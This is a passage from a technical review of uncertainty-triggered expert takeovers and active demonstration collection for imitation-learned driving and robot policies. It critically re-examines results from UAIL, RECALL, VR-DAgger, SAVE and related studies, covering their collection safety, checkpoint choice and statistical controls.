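| Labels per driver | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Expert turns per driver (average length) | – | – | 240 (5 s) | 120 (10 s) | 120 (10 s) |
| Distance during collection, all drivers | 100 km | 100 km | 200 km | 400 km | 400 km |
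| Collisions during collection | 5 | 10 | 50 | 120 | 80 |
| Per 100 km | 5.0 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| Collisions by final policies | 180 | 90 | 98 | 83 | 68 |
| Per 100 km | 12.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The differences, paired by driver, need their own table.

| Difference in collisions per 100 km | During collection (95% interval) | Final policies (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger minus matched control | −10.0 (−16 to −4) | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.6) |
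| Trigger minus noise | +10.0 (3 to 17) | −1.5 (−3.2 to 0.2) |

The results support the claim, since well-timed takeovers led to about a third fewer collisions than randomly timed ones. It is unclear whether the timing also improved the final policies. Policies trained with the trigger had 7.5 fewer collisions per 100 km than policies trained on plain demonstrations, but randomly timed takeovers, which don't use the score, gave a reduction of 6.5.

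Collecting data with the trigger also involved eight collisions per driver, compared with one when collecting data with noise. If policies trained on the trigger's data really have 1.5 fewer collisions per 100 km, each would have to drive about 470 km to make up for the seven extra collisions. A developer working on real roads might therefore reasonably choose noise.

### What a report must state

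Basic facts often go missing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found 89 papers with experiments on real robots, and 19 of them never gave the number of trials. A report on a collection method should include:

- the claim, the primary measure and any margin, and whether the experimenter fixed them in advance
- the definition of each infraction and the denominator of each rate
- whether the experts were people or programs, how many there were and how experienced they were
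- the starting policy and the data behind it
- the trigger's score, threshold and return rule, the noise level, and how much tuning each arm received
- the number and length of takeovers in each round, for both the trigger and the random control
- all the budgets, including time spent watching and labels used for validation
- the routes for collection, tuning and testing, the order of the arms, and who knew which method was running
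- every stopped session, safety override, equipment fault and exclusion
- the number of collections, training runs, checkpoints and trials, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint
- the raw counts for each driver, so that readers can recalculate the intervals

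## The 2019 driving experiment

Cui and colleagues tested UAIL by having people drive a simulated car under random switching, injected noise and an uncertainty trigger. They reported infractions during collection separately from the performance of the finished policies. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its learner was a 2017 network that received only the car's speed and one 200-by-88-pixel image at a time, and because the design lacks many of the controls described in the previous section.

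### The data sets

*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (Codevilla, Müller and colleagues, 2017) described the network and the kind of recordings the experiment started from. People drove around Town 1 of the CARLA simulator, and each frame came with a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The network needed the command to select the correct direction at a junction, because the same camera image can precede any of the turns.

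Cui and colleagues took the published recordings, deleted every file that contained an infraction and called the rest the passive set. According to the documentation of *imitation learning*, the code repository that links to the recordings, each file holds 200 data points, with fields for collisions, crossing into the opposite lane and driving on the pavement. Part of the passive set became the starter set. The experimenters then built five larger sets of equal size, each consisting of the starter set and one of these additions:

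- **Baseline:** a random sample of the passive set.
- **Active filter:** the passive files with the highest accumulated uncertainty.
- **Random switching:** new driving in which the learner had control 40% of the time, at random.
- **Random noise:** new driving with a random disturbance every 5 frames, within 30 degrees of the car's current heading.
- **UAIL:** new driving in which the person took over when the uncertainty score passed its threshold.

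Twelve people did the new driving in Town 1 with a steering-wheel controller. Eleven had a US driving licence and one had a learner's permit. Each condition had two hours of driving in total, or ten minutes per person if they shared it equally. Under UAIL the person steered even while the learner had control, so the trigger saved no labelling work and any benefit had to come from where the car went.

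Cui and colleagues set the conditions by trial and error. They wanted the learner to take control, or the noise to act, as often as possible while an experienced driver could still control the car.

The experiment tested the trained policies at junctions in Town 1 and in Town 2, which was new to the learner, with a balanced mix of left turns, right turns and straight crossings. The success rate is the share of tests completed.

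| Training data | Town 1: success | Town 1: km per infraction | Town 2: success | Town 2: km per infraction | Infraction rate during collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starter set | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.56 | not given |
| Baseline | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.47 | not given |
| Full passive set | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.55 | not given |
| Active filter | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 | not given |
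| Random switching | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 20.05% |
| Random noise | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 19.54% |
| UAIL | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 13.83% |

### Infractions during collection

The infraction rate under UAIL was 31% lower than under random switching and 29% lower than under random noise. Cui and colleagues conclude that collecting data with UAIL is safer than using the alternatives.

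The paper does not specify what the rate is a percentage of. If it is the share of frames, the car spent about 24 of its 120 minutes committing an infraction under random switching and about 17 under UAIL. If it is the share of 200-point files with at least one infraction, the total time could have been only a minute or two, and a one-frame scrape would count as much as one lasting the whole file. The rate also doesn't separate collisions from touching the kerb.

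The paper does not report how often the learner had control under UAIL either, and less learner control could explain the whole difference in infraction rates. Suppose people commit infractions on 5% of the frames they drive and the learner on 43%. If the learner has control 40% of the time, the overall rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 43% ≈ 20%, as under random switching. If the learner has control only 23% of the time, still at random moments, the rate falls to about 14%, as under UAIL. Showing that the uncertainty score chose good moments would require a comparison with random switching that gave the learner control equally often.

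A different problem with the noise condition is that the experimenters deliberately pushed the noise towards the limit of what drivers could handle. At 30 km/h, a car heading 30 degrees away from its lane moves sideways at about 4 metres per second and crosses a lane's width in roughly a second. In an example from Codevilla and colleagues, the car drifted for about a second and the driver took another second and a half to correct it. At ten frames a second, a driver in the 2019 experiment would have faced five new disturbances in that time. Gentler noise might well have caused fewer infractions than UAIL.

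The simulation's frame rate may have affected the results. In the test of UAIL's warnings, its 20 passes through the network slowed the simulation to about 3 frames a second. Injecting noise doesn't require these passes, and Cui and colleagues don't say whether all three conditions ran at the same speed. If the UAIL sessions ran in slow motion, the drivers had more time to react.

The gap could also be due to chance. The paper gives no confidence interval and no counts for individual drivers, and with only 12 drivers, a gap of this size can disappear once the analysis accounts for the similarity between frames from the same driver.

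Cui and colleagues don't report how many infractions occurred during plain demonstrations, though there were some, since they had to delete some of the original files. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that collecting data with UAIL is safer than using heavy noise or frequent random switching, but none that it is safer than letting a person drive normally. The opposite seems more likely when an imperfect learner has control part of the time.

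### How well the policies drove

UAIL's policy had the highest success rate in both towns. It beat random switching by 0.16 in Town 1 and 0.17 in Town 2. Its lead over random noise was only 0.01 in Town 1, where the drivers had collected the data, but 0.10 in Town 2.

A reliable lead in Town 2 would matter because a policy has to work on roads it was not trained on. Cui and colleagues don't give the number of tests. The 95% interval for the difference between 0.61 and 0.51 would run from about −0.04 to 0.24 with 100 independent tests per policy, and from about 0.03 to 0.17 with 400.

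Even a thousand tests of one trained network would not show how much the results change when training is repeated on the same data. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that the success rate of one driving model, trained 12 times with different random seeds, could vary by up to 42% in dense traffic and by 23% on empty roads. Starting from a network already trained on ordinary photographs reduced the variation to 4% on empty roads, but it was still 38% in dense traffic. Cui and colleagues used a different network and different tests, so these figures do not directly give the error in their comparison. The figures do make a lead of 0.10 unconvincing without repeated training, which Cui and colleagues do not report.

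The noise condition was also a weak version of DART. Cui and colleagues call it a one-step version, but they chose the noise level based on what drivers could tolerate instead of matching it to the learner's errors. The experiment therefore compares UAIL with only one noise setting, and a better one might have closed or reversed the gap in Town 2.

Distance per infraction reflects safety more closely than success does. By this measure, UAIL did best among the three sets of new driving, though all of the resulting policies were far too dangerous for a real road. When the distances are converted to infractions per kilometre, UAIL's policy had 1.14 in Town 1 and 1.59 in Town 2, compared with 1.33 and 1.96 for noise and 1.20 and 2.13 for random switching.

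But a policy can score better on this measure by failing to turn, as Cui and colleagues warn. A car that ignores a command to turn left and continues along a clear road misses its destination but may drive a long way without hitting anything. This could explain some odd results in the table. In Town 1, the baseline policy tied for the greatest distance per infraction although it succeeded in only about half of its tests. In Town 2, the starter policy succeeded in 24% of tests, the lowest share of any policy, yet it drove further per infraction than the policies trained on the full passive set, random switching or noise.

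Cui and colleagues write that adding data improved every model. This is true of success in both towns and of distance per infraction in Town 1. In Town 2, only the active filter and UAIL raised the distance above the starter policy's 0.56 km. The experimenters could have counted infractions separately per attempted left turn, right turn and straight crossing to find out whether the other policies had really become less safe.

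### Selecting from existing recordings

The active filter is a cleaner test of the uncertainty score than the driving conditions are. The filtered set and the baseline came from the same archive and were the same size, so human effort, frame rate and shared control could not affect the comparison. Training on the filtered set raised the success rate from 0.52 to 0.68 in Town 1 and from 0.34 to 0.51 in Town 2. Distance per infraction stayed at 0.90 km in Town 1 and rose from 0.47 to 0.67 km in Town 2.

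However, the paper reports only one random sample. Another might have contained more useful files, so a developer repeating the test should draw several samples and train more than one policy on each.

More surprisingly, the policy trained on the filtered set also did better than the one trained on the full passive set, despite using less data from the same archive. The policy trained on the full set succeeded in 55% of tests in Town 1 and 40% in Town 2. Cui and colleagues suggest that the recordings mixed different driving styles. For example, one person might slow down well before a corner while another brakes late. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to minimise squared error, which pulls its output towards the average of the two, and that average may suit neither approach to the corner. A smaller set with fewer styles could avoid this.

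The balance of situations in the data may also matter. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* points out that the most common patterns in the data can dominate what a policy learns. In town driving, the most common pattern is probably following the road, but the 2019 tests were all at junctions. UAIL's score tended to be higher on turns than when following the road, so ranking files by accumulated score would favour those with many turns, the kind of driving the tests required.

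Simply choosing the files with the most turns might have worked just as well. Every data point includes the driver's command, so a developer could identify those files and train a policy on them. If that policy performed as well as the filtered one, the uncertainty score would have added nothing beyond counting turns.

The filter may also have selected recoveries. Codevilla and colleagues injected noise into the steering during about 12 minutes of their two hours of driving, so the passive set probably included more than plain demonstrations, and the files with noise may have received high uncertainty scores. The published data record the added noise, so this would be easy to check too.

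The size of the full set is uncertain. Codevilla and colleagues used two hours of driving, but the repository's trained model comes from the paper that introduced the simulator, and that paper, *CARLA* (2017), describes about 14 hours. The larger figure seems to fit better, because the passive set had to supply both the starter set and a sample about as large as two hours of new driving. If the larger figure is right, the filtered set may have outperformed a collection several times its size.

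The filtered recordings also compare well with data from new driving. The policy trained on them drove further per infraction than UAIL's, by 0.02 km in Town 1 and 0.04 km in Town 2, but UAIL's had a higher success rate, by 0.06 and 0.10 respectively. Without uncertainty intervals, none of these differences is certain. Filtering requires no new driving, so a developer who already has a large archive would do well to filter it before letting a learner drive on a real road, though filtering can't add situations missing from the archive.

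### Did the drivers work equally hard?

Cui and colleagues intended to compare the methods at equal collection time and equal human effort. To check effort, they asked the participants to rank the three conditions by how easy the car was to drive, without telling them which condition was which. Tests on the rankings gave p-values of 0.481, 0.741 and 0.770, which they took as support for a fair comparison.

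A high p-value from 12 people is weak evidence of equal effort. If eight of them found noise harder than UAIL and four found it easier, a simple test of whether the split could be due to chance would still give a p-value of about 0.39. The paper also doesn't state how large a difference would still count as equal effort.

Averages can also hide strong disagreement. If six people rank UAIL as the easiest condition and six rank it as the hardest, its average rank is in the middle, although nobody ranked it there. Something like this seems to have happened, since Cui and colleagues report that experiences of UAIL fell into two groups. They call for further study before concluding that it is more efficient for certain users.

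Cui and colleagues suggest measuring each participant's locus of control, which is how far people believe that events depend on their own actions. A driver who likes to feel in charge may get frustrated when turning the wheel has no effect until the software hands over control. They also suggest recording how skilled participants are at driving and video games. Someone used to racing games may recover easily from disturbances that overwhelm other people.

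Effort includes tiredness, not only ease of driving. Codevilla and colleagues found that strong noise was "quite exhausting" for the driver, and they used injected noise for only about a tenth of their recordings, whereas the 2019 experiment used it throughout the noise condition. Ten minutes per person may be too short for tiredness to show, but a company that collects data all day would soon notice it. A better test would ask drivers about tiredness as well as ease, and would measure how quickly and accurately they correct the car at the start and end of a long session.

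Cui and colleagues also note the limitation that UAIL needs new expert demonstrations, which may be unavailable or undesirable. They propose using the uncertainty score in reinforcement learning instead, so that the learner could improve without more demonstrations, but they did not test this.

### A later test without human drivers

*Uncertainty-Driven Data Aggregation for Imitation Learning in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a later CARLA experiment that included UAIL and used a program as the expert. UAIL improved the policy over successive rounds and helped in new surroundings, but the final improvement was limited. The researchers attribute this to UAIL's older DAgger procedure. They got better results when they combined UAIL's dropout score with newer ways of choosing and storing training data, and better still with their own method of estimating uncertainty.

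Comparing two ways of gathering data with that newer procedure is more useful for safety. In one, the learner drove throughout, while in the other the expert took over when the researchers' uncertainty score passed a threshold. The policy trained with expert takeovers had a driving score of 27.9, 32% higher than the other policy's, although it handled traffic lights worse. The researchers noticed that the expert program often could not recover once the learner had driven onto the pavement or hit a lamppost, so its labels for those situations were poor. Earlier takeovers avoided some of these bad labels. The same effect may have helped UAIL in 2019, when its new recordings contained fewer infractions than those from the other two conditions.

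The 2024 results come from researchers who compared the finished policies produced by their own method and a rival one. The results include no count of infractions during data collection and no human drivers, so they do not confirm the 13.83% figure or the claim of equal effort.

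## Comparisons on later robot policies

The network in the 2019 driving experiment learned one task from one set of recordings. Many robot developers now start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes in camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs movements. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) mentions one, OpenVLA, which was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. A user then fine-tunes the model by training it further on demonstrations from their own robot and tasks.

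A pretrained robot policy can already do much of what an ordinary demonstration shows, so choosing demonstrations carefully may matter more than it did for small networks. Training on new demonstrations could also make the policy lose skills it already has.

The studies below measure how often the robot completes its task, not how safely it does so. A run counts as a success even if the robot knocks a glass off the table before putting a bowl on a plate, and as a failure if the robot stops halfway without harming anything.

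### Predicting when a robot needs help

INSIGHT is a help predictor for π0-FAST, a VLA that produces movements the way a language model produces text. It picks one token after another from a probability distribution, and the finished sequence encodes a short series of movements. INSIGHT calculates four numbers for each token:

- the entropy of the distribution
- the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability
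- an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty
- an estimate of epistemic uncertainty

The last two treat the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, as amounts of evidence. For the K highest-scoring tokens,

epistemic uncertainty = K / Σ (α + 1)

where α is the evidence for each token. Suppose two tokens have evidence of 10 each in one situation and 0.5 each in another. The probabilities are 50:50 both times, but the epistemic score is 2/22 ≈ 0.09 in the first case and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 in the second, where the network has little evidence for either token.

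A small second network takes these numbers for the whole sequence and outputs the probability that the robot needs help. Karli and colleagues trained it with two kinds of labels. For "strong" labels, an expert marked each step as needing help if the planned movement would not advance the task. "Weak" labels record only whether the whole run succeeded, so the network has to learn which steps led to failure. Training on weak labels combines the step scores with a formula that approximates their maximum, so one very bad step is enough to mark a run as a likely failure.

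In tests on a robot arm in a toy kitchen, the predictor with strong labels classified 89% of steps correctly and caught 78% of the steps where the expert thought the robot needed help. With weak labels, it classified 76% of steps correctly but caught only 19% of those where the expert thought the robot needed help. A conformal threshold on entropy alone classified about half the steps correctly, which suggests that the pattern across the tokens carries information that a single score loses.

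The strongly trained predictor triggered help requests on 47% of steps in failed runs and 5% of steps in successful ones. The 5% rate still amounts to about seven requests for every ten successful runs. The weakly trained version interrupted successful runs much less, but in failed runs it triggered requests on only about a tenth of steps, and those requests came later on average.

The strong labels describe progress rather than danger. By this definition, an arm hovering uselessly above a pot needs help, but an arm that will knock a cup off the table before reaching the pot may not. A developer who wanted a safety trigger would have to relabel the steps.

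### Starting demonstrations at the first uncertain state

In their RECALL study, Karli and Fitzgerald used INSIGHT to choose where new demonstrations start. They worked with LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, and gathered new data for five tasks on which their fine-tuned π0-FAST did badly.

1. The policy attempts a task while INSIGHT checks each step.
2. At the first step where INSIGHT predicts a need for help, the experimenters note the simulator's state.
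3. They reset the simulator to that state, and an expert demonstrates the rest of the task.
4. For the passive arm, the expert gives the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks, each from the task's normal start.
5. Each set of new demonstrations joins the original training data, and the policy trains further on the mixture.

The experimenters then ran each policy 50 times on every task, or 500 times in total. The table gives the number of successes with the strongly trained predictor.

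| Policy | All ten tasks (of 500) | Five tasks with new data (of 250) | Other five tasks (of 250) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new data | 299 | 80 | 219 |
| Passive demonstrations | 301 | 83 | 218 |
| Active demonstrations | 362 | 123 | 239 |

Demonstrations from the normal start barely raised success, even on the tasks they showed. Demonstrations from uncertain states raised success on those tasks from 32% to 49%. The active arm also led when the predictor was weakly trained, with 354 successes to 308.

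A developer whose pretrained robot keeps failing at a task should therefore find out where its attempts start to go wrong before recording more full-length demonstrations. However, the result doesn't show that this requires an uncertainty score, because the study didn't test demonstrations that start at random moments in the robot's attempts.

The active demonstrations were probably shorter than the passive ones, which makes the lead of active collection more impressive. It is harder to judge how much of the expert's time each method took, because an expert who joins a task in the middle first has to understand what has happened.

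Resetting is harder on a real robot than in a simulator. A person cannot easily put a half-toppled stack of bowls back exactly as it was, so the expert would usually have to take over as soon as the predictor triggered a request. Reaction time would then be a problem again, and bowls could break if the request came too late.

### How much the checkpoint matters

The 362 successes come from the best of 20 checkpoints, and the 301 from the best of 7. Karli and Fitzgerald chose each checkpoint using the same 500 trials they report, which favours the arm with more checkpoints. Their appendix also gives results for the other checkpoints, so the arms can be compared at the seven training steps where both were tested.

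| Training step | Active: success | Passive: success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 66.6% | 55.2% |
| 3,000 | 67.0% | 60.2% |
| 5,000 | 55.4% | 55.4% |
| 5,500 | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| 6,000 | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| 6,500 | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| 9,999 | 69.4% | 57.4% |

The active policy was ahead at six of these steps and tied at the other. Its average lead was 7.8 points, compared with 12.2 points between the best checkpoints, so comparing only the best checkpoints exaggerates its advantage but does not account for all of it.

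The significance test is less trustworthy because it allows for chance in the 500 trials but not in training. Karli and Fitzgerald report p = 0.0001 for the difference between the methods. But within a single training run, the active policy's success rate fell from 68.4% at step 4,500 to 55.4% at step 5,000. By the same test, that drop is even more significant than the difference between the methods.

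Checkpoints also complicate the comparison between requesting one demonstration per run and requesting several. In another arm, the expert demonstrated from every uncertain state in a run instead of only the first. The best policy succeeded 68.4% of the time, against 72.4% with one demonstration per run, and Karli and Fitzgerald conclude that the first uncertain state is enough. But they tested the policy trained on the larger data set at only four checkpoints. At those four, the policy trained with one demonstration per run never did better than 67.0%. The results don't show that the extra demonstrations were useless, though they may have helped little for the expert time they took.

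### When the advantage disappeared

The active arm's lead depended on how the data were normalised, a setting that many developers would overlook. Before training, software uses statistics from the data to rescale the robot's positions and movements so that typical values fall within a standard range. The main experiment recalculated these statistics after adding the new demonstrations. With the original statistics, the active policy succeeded 308 times and the passive one 303 times. With the weakly trained predictor, the figures were 329 and 311. Neither difference was significant.

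Karli and Fitzgerald suggest that the old statistics limit what the policy can learn from recoveries by keeping it close to its original behaviour. This is plausible because a recovery may involve positions that were rare in the original recordings. But they also tested fewer checkpoints with the old statistics, at only three steps for each arm of the strong-predictor comparison. At those same steps, the active policy with new statistics reached at most 67.0%, so the change in statistics accounts for about 5 of the 11 points by which its best result fell. The rest came from having fewer checkpoints to choose from.

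A developer comparing collection methods should try both sets of statistics in every arm and report all the results. Otherwise, a setting that happens to suit one kind of data can look like an advantage of the collection method.

The runs with old statistics also show that an overall success rate is not enough to evaluate an updated policy. At step 3,000, the active policy completed one task in 49 of 50 trials. At step 5,000, it never completed that task, though its overall success rate fell only from 61.6% to 49.6%. Retesting every skill after each update with new demonstrations is therefore necessary, including skills that the new data do not concern.

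### Training on the new demonstrations alone

Training on the new active demonstrations alone cut success to 28.4%. Networks trained only on new data often lose earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. On the five tasks without new demonstrations, success fell from 88% to 56%.

On the five tasks that the new demonstrations covered, the policy succeeded once in 250 trials, even though the demonstrations showed an expert completing those tasks. A likely reason is that the demonstrations started partway through, so they rarely showed how to begin. No policy was trained only on new passive demonstrations, so it is unclear whether data from uncertain states cause more forgetting than ordinary data.

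These runs used the old normalisation statistics, so the fairest comparison is with the mixture of old and new data under the same statistics, which reached 61.6%. Leaving out the old data lowered the result by about 33 points, to 28.4%. The gap from the headline 72.4% is larger, at 44 points.

Karli and Fitzgerald tried two ways to prevent forgetting without the old recordings. One was to make much smaller changes to the network at each training step. The other, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing weights that matter to earlier skills:

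loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ F × (new weight − old weight)²

Here F estimates how much the network's old predictions depend on a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods preserved the old skills, with about 91% success on the five tasks without new data. But the robot learned almost nothing on the other five tasks, where success started at 32% and ended at 34% with smaller changes and 32% with the penalty.

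Mixing in old recordings worked better, and the mixture did not need the whole archive. Recordings of all ten LIBERO-10 tasks gave 68.6% success overall. With recordings of only the five tasks that had new data, overall success was 63.2%, and success on the other five fell to 84%. A developer should therefore include recordings of every behaviour the robot must retain, such as slowing down near people, even when the new demonstrations are about opening drawers.

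### Reviewing short clips of failed runs

*VR-DAgger* (Zurbrügg, Portela and colleagues, 2026) lets a person make the final choice of where to start a demonstration, whereas the expert in RECALL demonstrated from whatever state the predictor chose. A simulated robot hand first attempts a task without supervision. If it fails, software runs the policy ten times at every step, with dropout, and finds the three moments where the planned movements vary most. A person in a virtual-reality headset watches a two-second clip around each moment, picks the one that most needs correction, and controls the hand from there until the end of the task.

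The comparison had three arms with 150 demonstrations each. One used only ordinary demonstrations. The other two each started with 50 ordinary demonstrations and added 100 corrections. In one of these, the person reviewed clips, and in the other the person watched whole failed runs and decided where to step in. Each result below is an average over three seeds. In the "hard" tests, the objects and the hand started in more varied positions, and no corrections came from such starts.

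| Task | Ordinary demonstrations | Whole runs reviewed | Clips reviewed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving a pan, standard | 50% | 67% | 72% |
| Moving a pan, hard | 30% | 34% | 36% |
| Opening a drawer, standard | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Opening a drawer, hard | 79% | 92% | 86% |
| Turning a valve, standard | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Turning a valve, hard | 84% | 98% | 92% |

Both kinds of correction, clips and whole runs, beat ordinary demonstrations on the pan task and in all the hard tests. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 50 to 150 raised success on the standard pan task only from 49% to 50%, much like the passive arm in RECALL. Clips did slightly better than whole runs on the pan task but worse in the hard drawer and valve tests.

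Showing the person clips instead of whole runs cut the time per correction from 20.5 to 12.5 seconds on the pan task, from 17.4 to 9.7 on the drawer and from 19.0 to 10.1 on the valve. Corrections from clips took only 0.7 to 2.3 seconds longer than ordinary demonstrations.

If the supervisor's time is scarce, the useful comparison is between 100 corrections from clips and 50 from whole runs, which took nearly as long. On the drawer, for example, the clips took about 970 seconds and the whole runs 870. The clips gave the better policy in five of the six tests, including 72% against 56% on the standard pan task and 92% against 83% on the hard valve task, and were one point behind in the sixth. This comparison supports the clips more strongly than the one at 150 demonstrations.

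It is less clear how much the dropout score contributed. The run was already known to have failed, and a person chose among the clips. In the tests, each task had an 8-second limit. If failed runs during collection were about as long, three two-second clips could cover up to three-quarters of a run, and a person might find the mistake just as well in three random clips. Zurbrügg and colleagues did not test random clips.

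The method also selects clips only after the robot has failed, so it cannot prevent that failure. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot, a developer would have to let the hand drop the pan first, and the supervisor would then have to recreate the scene or wait for the robot to repeat the mistake.

### Choosing demonstrations at random

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares another kind of active collection with random selection, both in simulation and on a robot arm. In this kind, the score decides which tasks an expert demonstrates and from which starting positions. The expert controls the robot throughout each demonstration, so collection should be about as safe as with ordinary demonstrations, provided the starting positions are safe.

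The policies they studied begin with random numbers and turn them into a series of movements through small changes. At each stage, the network outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next change. Römer and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders and compare their velocities:

score ≈ average over stages of s / (1 − s) × (difference in velocity)²

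where s runs from 0, pure noise, towards 1, a finished movement. The weight is 0.11 at s = 0.1 and 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement about a nearly finished movement counts about 80 times as much as early disagreement. The comparison uses the same half-finished movement for both copies. This helps with the problem of several valid actions: if both copies have learned that a robot can pass an object on either side, they can agree on the velocity for each path, even though their finished movements might go different ways.

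Their collection method, SAVE, averages the score over possible starting positions for each task. It then draws a task with probability proportional to that average raised to a power τ, and collects a demonstration from that task's most uncertain starting position. If there are two tasks with average scores of 2 and 1, setting τ = 2.5 gives the first a 2^2.5 / (2^2.5 + 1) ≈ 85% chance of being drawn, while τ = 0 makes both equally likely.

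The random arm requested the same number of demonstrations. The table gives average success over the last three rounds in simulation.

| Policy and test | Random selection | SAVE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small policy, pushing a T-shaped block | 46.3% | 59.3% |
| X-VLA, LIBERO tasks | 45.1% | 52.9% |
| FastWAM, LIBERO tasks | 64.8% | 74.8% |

On the physical arm, the tasks were to place a bowl, stack bowls, and put a plastic brick in a drawer and close it. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE had an average success rate of 47%, including partial credit for completed stages. This was 8 to 25 percentage points higher than the alternatives, which included random selection.

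These results support using an uncertainty score more strongly than RECALL's do, because the random arm received the same kind of demonstrations. However, the experimenters tried several values of τ for SAVE, while random selection has no comparable setting to tune. In one set of simulated tests, choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of evenly added 11.1 points, while choosing the starting position within a task by uncertainty added 3.4. Much of SAVE's advantage may therefore come from sending the expert to tasks that the robot has not learned yet.

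*RoboCopilot* (2025), which also used physical robots, reports that letting the robot act while a person intervened gave better data than passive demonstrations on tasks such as moving a beam into a bin. People needed to intervene less as training went on, which helps in deciding when to stop collecting data.

Römer and colleagues also used their score as an alarm while the robot was working. They set the threshold from successful runs only, so calibrating it required no failures. Averaged over simulated and real tests, the alarm stayed silent in 81% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of that figure and the share of failures caught, was 72%, which means it caught about 63% of failures. A robot that relied on it to call for help would get no warning of the rest. Cai and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated driving, where uncertainty rules with fixed thresholds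 triggered requests for help too rarely when safety was at risk.

### An uncertainty score from a single policy

Training two copies of a large policy takes a lot of compute. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second copy with a measure of how far a new situation lies from the training data in the policy's internal representation.

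A VLA converts each situation into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, before it chooses a movement. Keller and colleagues first measure how similar two embeddings are:

k = exp(−distance² / (2ℓ²))

where ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical situations have k = 1, and very different ones have k close to 0. The uncertainty of a new situation z is

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

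Z is the set of training situations, K contains the similarities between all pairs of them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. The expression is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data. The matrix K prevents near-duplicate recordings from counting as independent evidence.

With a single training situation, the formula reduces to 1 − k² / (1 + λ). For λ = 0.001, the uncertainty is about 0.001 if the new situation is identical to the training one (k = 1), 0.19 if k = 0.9, and 0.75 if k = 0.5. The calculation does not use the expert's actions, so low uncertainty shows that the robot has data for a situation but not that it has learned what to do there.

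Keller and colleagues tested the score by using it in SAVE. SmolVLA, a VLA, started with demonstrations of three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, and each method then requested demonstrations from an existing collection 75 times. The final success rates are averages over three runs.

| Selection method | Final success rate | New demonstrations received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 54.7% | 46 |
| SAVE with the two-policy score of Römer and colleagues | 61.9% | 69 |
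| SAVE with another two-policy score | 64.4% | 63 |
| SAVE with the new single-policy score | 65.7% | 75 |

The new score did about as well as the two-policy scores and took about one minute of computing per round instead of 44. But the random arm was at a disadvantage because more than a third of its requests returned demonstrations that the policy already had. Keller and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't separate the effect of better choices from the effect of fewer repeats.

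Intermediate results give a rough idea of how much the repeats matter. After ten rounds, the two-policy methods had each made 50 requests and so had at most 50 new demonstrations. Their policies succeeded 56.7% and 59.0% of the time. Random selection ended with 46 new demonstrations and a success rate of 54.7%, after five more rounds of training. With roughly equal numbers of new demonstrations, the lead shrinks to between 2 and 4 points. The random arm's results had a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, so a lead that small could easily be due to chance. A random arm that never requested the same demonstration twice would settle the question with little extra work.

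Counting demonstrations may replace the uncertainty score for some purposes. Keller and colleagues ranked the tasks by how many demonstrations of each the policy had seen, and this predicted success at least as well as any of the uncertainty scores. A developer with a fixed list of tasks could record more demonstrations of the tasks that have the fewest. Counting is another easy baseline worth adding to such experiments, although it can't help with a new task or an unfamiliar kitchen.

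### Unfamiliar situations and harmful ones

A safety trigger must distinguish attempts that will fail from attempts at the same task that will succeed, which is harder than finding tasks without data. Keller and colleagues tested this after ten rounds of random collection. They measured how often a failed attempt received a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 0.50. Their best score reached 0.61, and the score from Römer and colleagues reached 0.55. Part of the difficulty was chance, because about 44% of the variation in outcomes occurred between repeated attempts from the same starting position, and no score calculated at the start could predict that variation.

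The scores did better when the experimenters deliberately changed the inputs, but they didn't rise in proportion to the harm. Mild image noise raised the score for the robot's wrist camera without reducing success. When the robot's reported hand position was wrong by 3 centimetres, one version of the whole-policy score didn't respond, and the others detected the error only slightly better than chance. A score computed only from the robot's reported state detected it every time. A developer could therefore monitor each sensor separately, as well as the policy as a whole.

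Handing over control did not always help either. In these tests, a stronger policy stood in for the expert and took over from the start of a task. When the wrist camera went black, the stronger policy succeeded in half of its attempts and the original policy in none. But when something hid most of the target object, the stronger policy did 9 points worse than the original. Before relying on a trigger, a developer should check that the expert does better than the policy in the situations that activate the trigger.

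None of the four studies in the table below reports counts of collisions, dropped objects or excessive force. Repeating the studies on physical robots would provide these counts if the experimenters logged such events during both data collection and the final tests.

| Study | Arms | What was held equal | Safety during collection | Safety of the policy | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
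| Karli and Fitzgerald, simulation | Demonstrations from the first uncertain state or the normal start | Tasks and number of demonstrations | Not measured | Not measured | 72.4% against 60.2% success; 61.6% against 60.6% with old statistics |
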